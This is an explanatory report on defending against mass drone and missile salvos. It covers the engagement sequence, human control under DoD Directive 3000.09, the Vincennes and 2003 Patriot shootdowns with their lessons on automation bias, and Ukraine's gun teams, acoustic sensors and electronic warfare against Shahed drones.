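# Defending against mass drone and missile salvos in Israel, Ukraine and the Red Sea

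## How an air defense engagement works and where a human can decide

Air defense means finding incoming aircraft, missiles and drones and destroying or diverting them before they reach their targets. Since 2022, Ukraine, Israel and the US Navy have all had to defend against salvos, which are groups of missiles or drones fired to arrive close together. Many of these weapons were Shahed-type drones, which are cheap, have a long range and explode at their target (Russia calls its versions Geran). Others were cruise missiles, which fly like small jet aircraft, and ballistic missiles, which a rocket launches onto a high arc. The defenders used guns, jammers and interceptors, which are missiles or drones built to destroy incoming ones.

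Much of this equipment can run by itself to some degree, but militaries rarely disclose how much of that ability they use on a given night. Even if a manual shows that a system can fire without approval, its operators may never have let it. Breaking an interception into steps makes it easier to distinguish what a system can do from how militaries use it.

### One drone, seven steps

The engagement sequence is detect, track, identify, decide, fire, guide and assess. Suppose a single Shahed-type drone is flying toward a power station at night, and a nearby crew has a radar, a camera and a launcher with a few missiles.

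The radar sends out pulses and picks up echoes from everything around it, including birds, rain and trucks. Software filters out most of the clutter, but people choose the settings, and a filter that discards every echo slower than 200 km/h will discard slow drones along with the birds. People can also detect drones by ear or through a camera, but only over a short distance. Tracking software then joins successive echoes into a line and works out the drone's course, speed and likely point of arrival. A crew could do this by hand for one drone, but not for thirty.

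Identification is harder to automate. Software can compare the track's speed and height with those of known types, check it against flight plans, and query it by radio using identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken set is silent too. A person can get information the software may not have, for example by phoning to ask whether a helicopter is in the area. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his time leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue that sensors tell targets apart far more easily in the sky than on a city street, where a child crouching by the road might be playing or planting a bomb. That seems right for one drone on a quiet night, but it is less convincing when the defender's own fighter jets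 are hunting the same drones.

Deciding to shoot means judging whether a drone is worth a missile or is heading for an empty field, and choosing which launcher should fire and when. Software can rank the threats and recommend a response, which a person then accepts, delays or refuses. It can also act on its own ranking if someone has switched on a mode that allows it. The person or the software then fires by sending a launch command.

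After launch, most of the process is automated. The ground radar may send the missile course corrections, or the missile's own seeker may find the drone and steer the last stretch (terminal guidance). Some interceptor drones instead have a pilot who steers by video. A person or the system then assesses the result. If the track breaks up on the radar, the drone is probably destroyed, and the camera may confirm it. Mistaking a hit for a miss wastes a second missile, while the opposite error lets the drone through.

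A few weapons can run the whole sequence alone, among them Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that is a warship's last defense. But a machine can also perform nearly all of it and leave the choice of target to a person. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy, classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if an operator selects the individual target or the specific group of targets. The weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the interceptor to its target.

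### Approving a shot and writing a rule

In one common arrangement, called "human in the loop", the system cannot fire at a target until a person approves it. In the other, "human on the loop", the system selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, only the second system fires. An overwhelmed operator therefore lets drones through in the first arrangement, and in the second may fail to stop the weapon from hitting the wrong aircraft.

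The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones. The directive's glossary counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a system that a US document calls "autonomous" may well have an operator who can stop it.

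A person can also decide long before any target appears. Suppose that at midnight an officer sets the software to fire, until 4 a.m., at anything that comes from the north below 1,000 meters, flies at 100 to 250 km/h and gives no IFF reply. At 2:13 the software applies this rule to an object that nobody had seen at midnight. The officer decided to fire on a class of objects, and how good that decision is depends on what the officer thought of in advance. A friendly light plane with a dead radio could meet every condition. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes automated air defenses as completing engagements without human intervention, within narrow limits that a person has set beforehand. By contrast, a fire-and-forget missile attacks a target that someone has already chosen.

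Some engagements fall between approving every shot and writing a general rule. In these cases, the directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", which can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft. An officer who marks twelve tracks on a screen and orders the system to engage them has therefore selected the targets, even if software chooses the order and timing of the shots. If the officer instead enables fire against all Shahed-type drones, the officer has not selected the targets, and the weapon is operating as an autonomous one. The officer may have pressed a single button in either case. At a September 2026 hearing in Washington, a witness warned against treating an approval button as enough to show control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

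### How much time there is

How much a person can check depends first on the speed of the threat. The speeds below are assumed round numbers, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Threat | Assumed speed | Time to cover 10 km | Detection distance that gives five minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shahed-type drone | 180 km/h (50 m/s) | 200 seconds | 15 km |
| Jet-powered drone | 600 km/h (167 m/s) | 60 seconds | 50 km |
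| Cruise missile | 290 m/s (1,044 km/h) | 34 seconds | 87 km |

If the radar detects each of these at 10 km and the crew takes 30 seconds to identify it and decide, the Shahed is still 8.5 km away, which leaves time for the phone call about the helicopter. The jet-powered drone is 5 km away. The cruise missile is 1.3 km away, less than five seconds from impact, and the crew has not yet launched an interceptor.

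Earlier detection would fix this, but the curve of the Earth limits how far away a radar can detect a low-flying target. The radar horizon in kilometers is roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's height and the target's height in meters. For a radar 20 meters up and a cruise missile flying at 10 meters, the horizon is about 31 km away, or 108 seconds of flight. Getting the full five minutes would require a radar on an aircraft, or another radar farther forward that passes on its tracks.

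A ballistic missile detected early can leave people more time to decide than a slower cruise missile detected late. At an assumed speed of 2 km per second, a ballistic missile covers the last 10 km in five seconds, which is too little time for anyone to deliberate. But its rocket burns hot enough for satellites to detect the launch, and its high arc brings it above the horizon of distant radars, so defenders usually detect it minutes before impact. A crew can use those minutes to work out where the missile will land and whether to engage it.

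### When there are too many

Saturation occurs when more threats arrive than the defense can engage in the time it has. Attackers fire salvos to cause it. Suppose a crew needs 30 seconds per target. In five minutes it can engage ten, so if thirty drones arrive in that time, twenty get past. Engaging all thirty would take three crews that divide the targets without overlap, or one crew that needs only ten seconds per target. If the same thirty drones arrived at even intervals over an hour, the original crew would have two minutes for each and could engage them all.

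Automation may be able to cut the time per target from 30 seconds to 10, but the faster pace helps only when handling time limits the defense. If the crew facing the thirty drones has only twelve interceptors, tripling its speed raises the number of drones it can engage from ten to twelve, and then the launcher is empty. If the radar detects only eight of the thirty because the others are flying low behind a ridge, the extra speed gains nothing, since the slower crew already had time for eight.

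How the 30 seconds are divided also matters. If people spend ten of them identifying the drone and approving the shot, and the guidance radar is steering a missile for the other twenty, then removing the people raises the number of engagements only from ten to fifteen, and half the drones still get through. A second guidance radar might help more than a fully automatic mode.

Software can save most of a crew's time by merging duplicate tracks, ranking the threats and assigning each one to a launcher, while still waiting for a person to approve the launch. Letting that person approve a marked group of twelve targets at once saves more time. The argument for letting a machine fire by itself is strongest where, even with all this help, waiting for human approval still lets targets through. That will seldom happen with a handful of Shaheds, but it could easily happen when several cruise missiles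 come over the horizon together.

### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

US forces follow Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) explains that the directive sets out when a weapon needs an extra review by senior officials. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. An autonomous weapon normally needs three signatures before formal development and three more before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third signature comes from the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

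Air defense weapons can be exempt from that review under paragraph 1.2.d(2), which covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" in local defense, to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks." The weapon must protect either an installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship, with people on board. An exempt weapon still has to go through realistic testing and a legal review, its operators need training, and the reason the exemption applies must be documented during acquisition. Its design must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

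Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 policy, annotated the new version line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He reads "materiel" as objects, not people, and gives aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as examples. The wording alone would therefore not stop a supervised weapon from firing at a crewed plane. Scharre also notes that the 2012 version required the weapon to be in the same place as the people it defended, where someone could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that condition and allows defense over a network.

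The exemption depends on human supervision. Under the directive, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." When a Shahed is 10 km away, a supervisor has time to look at the track, doubt it and cancel the engagement. When a gun opens fire in the last few seconds of a cruise missile's flight, the supervisor has almost no time to do this, and the human decision that matters is the earlier one to switch on the automatic mode. Supervisors can therefore do least against time-critical attacks, which are one of the two reasons for the exemption.

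The directive is also limited as evidence because it binds US forces, not Israel's or Ukraine's, and governs what the Pentagon may build and field. Scharre notes that both Aegis, the Navy's shipboard combat system, and the Army's Patriot have modes with varying levels of autonomy. The directive cannot show which mode a crew had selected during a particular attack.

A newer version may be on its way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put US and allied forces at risk, and asked what would offset the danger if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. Others debated the definitions. Just Security's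 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favored a modest update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. For air defense, that could cover the program that assigns targets across a network of launchers, as well as the launchers themselves.

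The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No published revision was known by early December, and on 16 September Oliverio still cited the 2023 directive as the rule. The Pentagon may have changed the text without releasing it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, but notifying them does not make the change public. The 2023 exemption is the latest one publicly available.

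## What Aegis and Patriot could do alone, and the mistaken shootdowns of 1988 and 2003

By the time Russia began firing Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2022, Aegis and Patriot had for decades been able to shoot without a person's approval. Their crews had also mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two coalition jets in 2003. Investigators described those errors in far more detail than militaries usually publish about a battle.

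### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The radar starts and maintains tracks automatically. Software called Command and Decision merges those tracks with data from other sensors into one picture for the crew in the combat information center, where they control the ship's weapons. Operators then select a weapon, according to an outline of the sequence from Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's shipbuilding and weapons office.

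The operators' role after that depends on the mode. In manual mode, a person orders each step toward the launch and the computers work out the aiming. In semi-automatic mode, the software also prepares the engagement, but a person must give the order to fire. In automatic mode, often called Auto-Special, the software fires at any track that meets conditions the crew has set, while the crew watches and cancels if necessary.

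The crew sets those conditions in advance through rules called "doctrine statements", some for identification and others for engagement. Suppose one statement labels as hostile any track that comes from the north above a certain speed and gives no IFF reply, and another orders missiles against hostile tracks within 30 km. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they will make the system fire at a fast friendly jet from the north if its IFF set has failed, even though neither mentions jets. A statement can also cover just one sector or type of threat, so a ship "in automatic" may still have most of the sky under manual control.

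The Navy keeps real doctrine statements secret, but *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, its specification for ships' combat system manuals, gives some idea of what the Navy considers normal. It requires writers to treat manual mode as the baseline, describe automatic and semi-automatic operation as alternates, and explain how the crew inserts doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions." The specification does not show what a captain selects when missiles are on the way.

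### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield Iran's air force also used. Flight 655 was bound for Dubai and 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after takeoff, Vincennes destroyed it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew reported and remembered, and found that the two disagreed on most of the important points.

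| | Aegis data tapes | Vincennes's report after the shootdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF signal | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude | 12,950 feet at launch, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots (713 km/h) | 445 knots (824 km/h) |

Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used code 1100. The false reading came from a separate IFF display, whose listening range an operator had to adjust by hand to follow the target. He left the range set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and the display probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, in weather that carried radio signals unusually far. He announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR",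 meaning a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, but nobody else questioned the label.

Then, when the airliner was about 15 nautical miles (28 km) away, another operator began calling out that it was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defense had the same information on his console, but he passed on the spoken reports without checking it. Rogers was watching the large screens, which could not display altitude in real time. Navy medical specialists suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment," in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it.

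People made the decision to fire. Rogers told the task force commander that he meant to engage at 20 nautical miles (37 km). The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Rogers then held his fire past that distance, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The aircraft did not answer the radio warnings. When the airliner was about 10 nautical miles (19 km) away, Rogers turned the firing key, and a crew member who had asked for spoken confirmation of the order pressed the button authorizing the launch. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was in its automatic anti-air mode but had "hold fire" on. The other was out of order. The released text of the investigation has a heading for combat systems doctrine with nothing under it, so the public does not know which doctrine statements the crew had active.

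Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide, because he was focused mostly on the gunboats.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. The case is weak evidence that crews trust machines too much, since this crew acted on spoken reports that contradicted the ship's computer data. But more automation might not have saved the airliner. Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral William Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Operating automatically, Aegis would have ignored the climbing Airbus if its doctrine statement was written for sea-skimming missiles, but would have fired if the statement covered every unidentified aircraft closing on the ship.

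Crowe doubted that the errors had changed the outcome, because the aircraft would still have been unidentified, closing on a ship in a gunfight and ignoring its calls. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The timing gives Crist some support. Rogers let the aircraft pass his own 20-mile line, then decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that it was descending, although he was also running out of distance.

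*The Fog of War*, a later account from the Navy's own Naval History and Heritage Command, attributes part of the confusion to the computers. In this account, Rogers asked about the airliner by its original track number, 4474, and was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was true of 4474, but Aegis had by then given that number to a US Navy jet and was tracking the airliner as 4131. Fogarty had ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that does not rule out someone calling up the old number. His timeline records a crew member selecting 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed in the ship's mistaken report.

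The frigate USS Sides was about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes and also tracked the airliner climbing. Her captain judged it civilian but did not pass this on, according to Naval History and Heritage Command, because he assumed the Aegis radar on Vincennes gave a better picture than his own. The Aegis data was accurate, but the people advising Rogers were no longer using it.

### Patriot's two modes

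Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based air and missile defense system. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where a screen shows the computers' assessments of each target as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize an engagement before the system fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

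A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defense against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works lower, among airliners and friendly jets, where software can more easily misidentify a target. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement without taking over. Some in the Army wanted to make it the normal way to fight. Hawley's early studies supported the opposite view for attacks by aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use the automatic mode.

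That changed when the Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles. Hawley considers those engagements too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for its Al Samoud. A battery would have had less time to respond, because its radar had to find the missile first. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no one was hurt, and the Army ended the war with great confidence in the mode.

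Using automatic mode against ballistic missiles and keeping people in charge of shots at aircraft is sensible, but it works only if the software can tell the two apart. If the software labels a jet as a ballistic missile, the system can fire at the jet without waiting for a person to approve the shot.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and judged eight to be successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot crews also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen.

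The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The IFF query got no reply, and the crew fired.

The British board of inquiry found a long chain of causes, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that coalition aircraft also used, though the codes would not have helped if the Tornado's whole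 IFF set had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The British board put the time to decide at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. They may have been timing different things. The crew could have asked the neighboring battery what it had on its screen if there was a minute, but in ten seconds it could do little more than decide whether to trust the symbol. The public accounts also leave it unclear whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The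 British board wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but the Defense Science Board called the operating protocol in the war "largely automatic." US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. As Hawley recounts, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that they were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was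 ready, the system fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

Commanders had added a human step here, and a person carried it out. But the step that released the weapon sounded like preparation, so the director unintentionally authorized it to fire.

Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the director. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military inquiry attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley called this hindsight and thought the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to argue that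 flaws in military acquisition and software development contribute to such accidents. The false track and the overly broad missile criteria fit that argument well, but Vincennes fits it less well unless the reused track number misled the crew.

### Why trusting the software failed

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defense units did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone." The Army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but the war had nine ballistic missile engagements and 41,000 coalition sorties.

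The last point is partly arithmetic. Suppose the software mislabels about one friendly flight in 20,000 as a missile, an apparently excellent record. Over 41,000 flights, it would make about two such errors. With only nine real missiles, two of the eleven tracks labeled as missiles would be wrong. That is 18 percent, which matches the actual share of Patriot's engagements in the war that hit friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles, only about 1 percent of the missile labels would have been wrong. Trusting the label is therefore much safer during a huge salvo than when nearly everything in the air is friendly. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

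Hawley investigated why crews had trusted the label. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and the warnings had not reached the training courses. Instead, the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It drilled them in routines and often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied."

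Hawley calls the result "automation bias", an unwarranted reliance on automation that leads people to monitor it poorly and accept its recommendations without thinking. The Patriot crew's response to the symbol that marked the Tornado as a missile fits this definition. The Vincennes crew did nearly the opposite when it ignored correct data on its own consoles, and the captain of USS Sides made a third kind of mistake by trusting another ship's computers to inform its crew.

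By 2006 the Army was testing new Patriot software and a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough. Mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still far too common in the test. The test crews' poor preparation, which Hawley had warned about during their training, may explain some of them. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that such mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

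Hawley had come to doubt that better training would be enough. The general who asked for his investigation had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argued that people cannot stay alert for long when nothing unusual happens, and that they are slow to understand a situation they have only been watching. He also thought that a poorly trained crew leaves a system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

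### What people expected by 2022

By 2022, two beliefs had become common among people who studied these systems. The first was that large salvos would force defenders into automatic modes. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepted this for attacks by many ballistic missiles at once, which could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each shot. He even warned that crews might trust the automation too little and restrict its use. The Pentagon's 2012 policy included an exemption for such saturation attacks.

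The second belief was that people supervise automatic modes badly. If both beliefs were true, defenders would depend most on automation in the attacks that left supervisors the least time to catch its mistakes.

The evidence for the first belief came mostly from calculations and from what engineers had designed the systems to do. None of the three shootdowns happened during a saturation attack. Patriot shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 after misclassifying a single track in each case, and gunboats, not aircraft, overloaded Vincennes.

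The second belief had better evidence, including years of Patriot tests and research on other automated systems, such as aircraft flight controls. But the Patriot crews also had short training, poor communications and orders to trust the software, so their failures could not show how well a properly prepared crew would do. Hawley himself wrote in 2017 that he was no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

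## Ukraine, 2022 to 2024: gun crews, sound sensors and jammers against Shahed drones

Ukraine shot down its first Shahed-type drones in mid-September 2022, according to the Kyiv Independent's *One night with Ukrainian drone hunters near Russia*. That autumn Russia sent hundreds of them against electrical substations and fired cruise and ballistic missiles at larger targets, according to *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence*, by the London defense think tank RUSI. Ukraine used software mainly to find and follow the drones and left much of the shooting to people with machine guns, although many people had expected attacks on this scale to push defenders into letting their systems fire automatically.

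A single Shahed, which flies at up to about 185 km/h, is not hard to stop. Colonel Denys Smazhnyi of the Ukrainian Air Force says in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Air Force officer Denys Smazhnyi* that the problem is how many there are. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that each one costs $35,000. Kyiv Independent puts the price at $50,000, and that of a shot from IRIS-T or NASAMS, two Western missile systems, at about $1 million. Even when one missile was enough, it cost at least 20 times as much as the drone.

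The supply of missiles mattered more than their price. Smazhnyi says Ukraine's one advantage in February 2022 was a sufficient stock of missiles for its outdated Soviet launchers, but three years of war used up much of that stock. A missile fired at a drone can't be used against a cruise missile later. In Ukrinform's *Enemy Shahed drones targeted mainly by mobile fire teams*, Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat cited limited deliveries of guided missiles to explain why commanders relied on gun teams.

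### Finding one drone

Trees and buildings can hide a low-flying Shahed from radar because radar beams travel in straight lines, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Defence against the devil* (2023) explains. But people and microphones can detect its approach by the sound of its engine, which hums like a moped's.

A Ukrainian group called Sky Fortress began installing microphones in the winter of 2022. Each sensor is an Android phone in a flat box about 30 cm across, which records constantly and sends data over the mobile network, according to Petrov's *Ukraine conflict*. General James Hecker, then head of US Air Forces in Europe, put their number at 6,000 in February 2024 (The War Zone, *Ukraine Using Thousands Of Networked Microphones To Track Russian Drones*) and at about 9,500 by July (Defense One, *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones*, 2024). At less than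 $500 each, all 9,500 cost under $4.75 million, roughly the price of one or two Patriot interceptors.

One microphone can only show that a drone is somewhere nearby. Software compares the sound from several microphones to work out the drone's position and build a track. Sound from 3 km away takes about nine seconds to arrive, and the drone flies another 450 meters in that time, so an accurate track has to allow for the delay. Russian units have tried to muffle their drones, forcing changes to the detection software, according to Online.UA's *Ukraine has adopted a new strategy to protect the sky*.

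*UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026), from NATO's lessons-learned center (JALLC), puts Ukraine's acoustic network at about 14,000 sensors and mentions reports that Ukraine stopped 80 of 84 drones in one attack. Without a similar attack to compare it with, nobody can tell how much the sensors contributed.

Civilians fill some of the remaining gaps by using a phone app called ePPO to report drones and missiles they see or hear. Their reports appear on air defense officers' maps in two to seven seconds, according to Perepechko in *The "ePPO" application helps to close the Ukrainian sky by 80%*. The 80% figure in the title comes from a deputy defense minister, and it is unclear what it is a percentage of. The app's developer, Hennadiy Suldin, says in Media Center Ukraine's *The ePPO app (electronic air defense forces app) will now notify users* that the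 software also draws a probable route and predicts where the target will be in ten minutes. A Shahed covers about 31 km in that time. In Ukrinform's *Ingenious mobile app helps down first Russian missile in Ukraine*, he says users spotted a Kalibr cruise missile that radar had missed, and a crew shot it down with a shoulder-fired missile.

The prediction is useful only if the drone keeps to its route. In NV's *How territorial defense units protect Kyiv from enemy drones*, a soldier explains that Shaheds often change course and height, and that some switch off their engines and glide. A gliding drone is much harder for microphones or people to hear.

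Data from the Sky Fortress sensors goes into Virazh, Ukraine's national command network. Ukraine wrote its own software to connect Soviet and Western weapons, Smazhnyi says. Gun teams follow the drones on tablets. In The Economist's article *The war in the air* (2023), a gunner south of Kyiv says a drone first appears as a moving dot on Kropyva, a Ukrainian mapping program, and he hears it a few minutes later.

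### What the gun team decided

A mobile team usually had a pickup truck, a driver, a heavy machine gunner and someone with a shoulder-fired missile, an Air Force spokesman said in RBC-Ukraine's *Air Force unveils details on Shahed targeting*. Many also carried searchlights and thermal sights. Hecker said Ukraine could train someone to use the guns in six hours.

In late March 2024 a Kyiv Independent reporter spent a night with one of these teams in the Sumy region, near the Russian border. Russia launched 60 drones at Ukraine that night. The squad leader, call sign Dias, learned at about 10 p.m. that Shaheds were approaching, and his team drove out to a field. The soldiers watched the map on a tablet while searchlights swept the sky. When the drones turned west, Dias worked out their course and ordered the team to a new position. Drones kept disappearing from the map, and he used his knowledge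 of the terrain to guess where they would reappear. At one point the map showed a cruise missile passing overhead, but nobody heard it. By dawn the team had not engaged any drones.

Dias said that precise shooting starts at 600 meters, which leaves about 12 seconds before the drone is overhead. His team could never fire in some sectors, because the bullets would come down on people.

| Time before the drone arrives | Work done by software | Work done by people |
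| --- | --- | --- |
| About 40 minutes | Passes on tracks and warnings | Commanders send teams to their positions |
| 10 minutes | Predicts the drone's position | The leader chooses where to wait |
| A few minutes | Shows a moving dot on the tablet | The crew listens and searches with lights |
| 12 seconds | None | The gunner aims and fires |

The table is a rough composite of times from different units. The 40 minutes come from Gwara Media's *Ukrainian mobile firing groups hunt for Russian Shaheds*, about a team in the Kharkiv region. At the end of the sequence, a person still had to hit a small, dark object with a machine gun.

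Removing that person's approval would have saved almost nothing. Russia sometimes sent dozens of drones and missiles down one corridor to exhaust the local teams' ammunition, and The Economist reported that this sometimes worked. Dias was short of soldiers, weapons and trucks. His unit had shot down six Shaheds since July 2023. More guns along the route would have helped him more than a faster decision. By July 2026 Ukraine had placed such teams in depth across the country, and RUSI's Justin Bronk called them "increasingly successful" in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026). Faster jet-powered drones had by then made the job harder, however.

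### Gepard, where the computer aims

The Gepard automates much more of the sequence. It is a German anti-aircraft vehicle from the 1970s, with two 35 mm guns on a tank chassis. Germany delivered 15 in July 2022, according to Euronews (2026), and had sent 57 by December 2024, according to Janes.

A Gepard crew explained in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Iron Dome* that one radar searches for targets up to 15 km away and a second locks on to the target the gunner picks. The computer then aims the guns, and the commander gives the order to fire once the drone is in range. A gunner on another Gepard told AFP, in a report carried by Kyiv Post, that he waits for the computer's signal and passes it to the commander, who fires. By both accounts, the Gepard operated with a human in the loop.

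The crew had time for this, because a Shahed needs nearly five minutes to cross the radar's 15 km range. The guns reach about 4 km, but the first crew sometimes let a drone come within 1.5 km to be surer of hitting it, which still left 29 seconds. A cruise missile at 650 km/h, about the speed of one that the AFP crew had shot down, would cover that distance in eight seconds. Even then, the commander could give the order in time if the computer had already aimed the guns.

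The Gepard crew that spoke to AFP said it had shot down four drones and two missiles in nearly a year and missed none. Crews often misjudge their own misses, and this record leaves out any drones that never came within the gun's range. Still, Ukraine found the Gepards useful enough to place some beside its Patriot batteries to protect them from Shaheds.

### Sending a drone to the wrong place

Electronic warfare can stop a drone without anyone shooting at it. A Shahed determines its position using satellite signals and an inertial system, which measures the drone's movements from a known starting point. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones, as Kyiv Post explains.

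Spoofing sends a drone false signals that make it miscalculate its position. If the drone calculates that it is 5 km east of its real position, its autopilot steers west to correct the error, and it ends up 5 km west of its target. John Hardie, a Russia analyst in Washington, told Euronews (2024) that spoofing can get past the Shahed's protection against jamming because the drone does not detect the change. Ihnat confirmed in Militarnyi's *Pokrova EW system, which successfully neutralizes Shaheds, has been launched in Ukraine* that the military uses Pokrova, Ukraine's national spoofing system.

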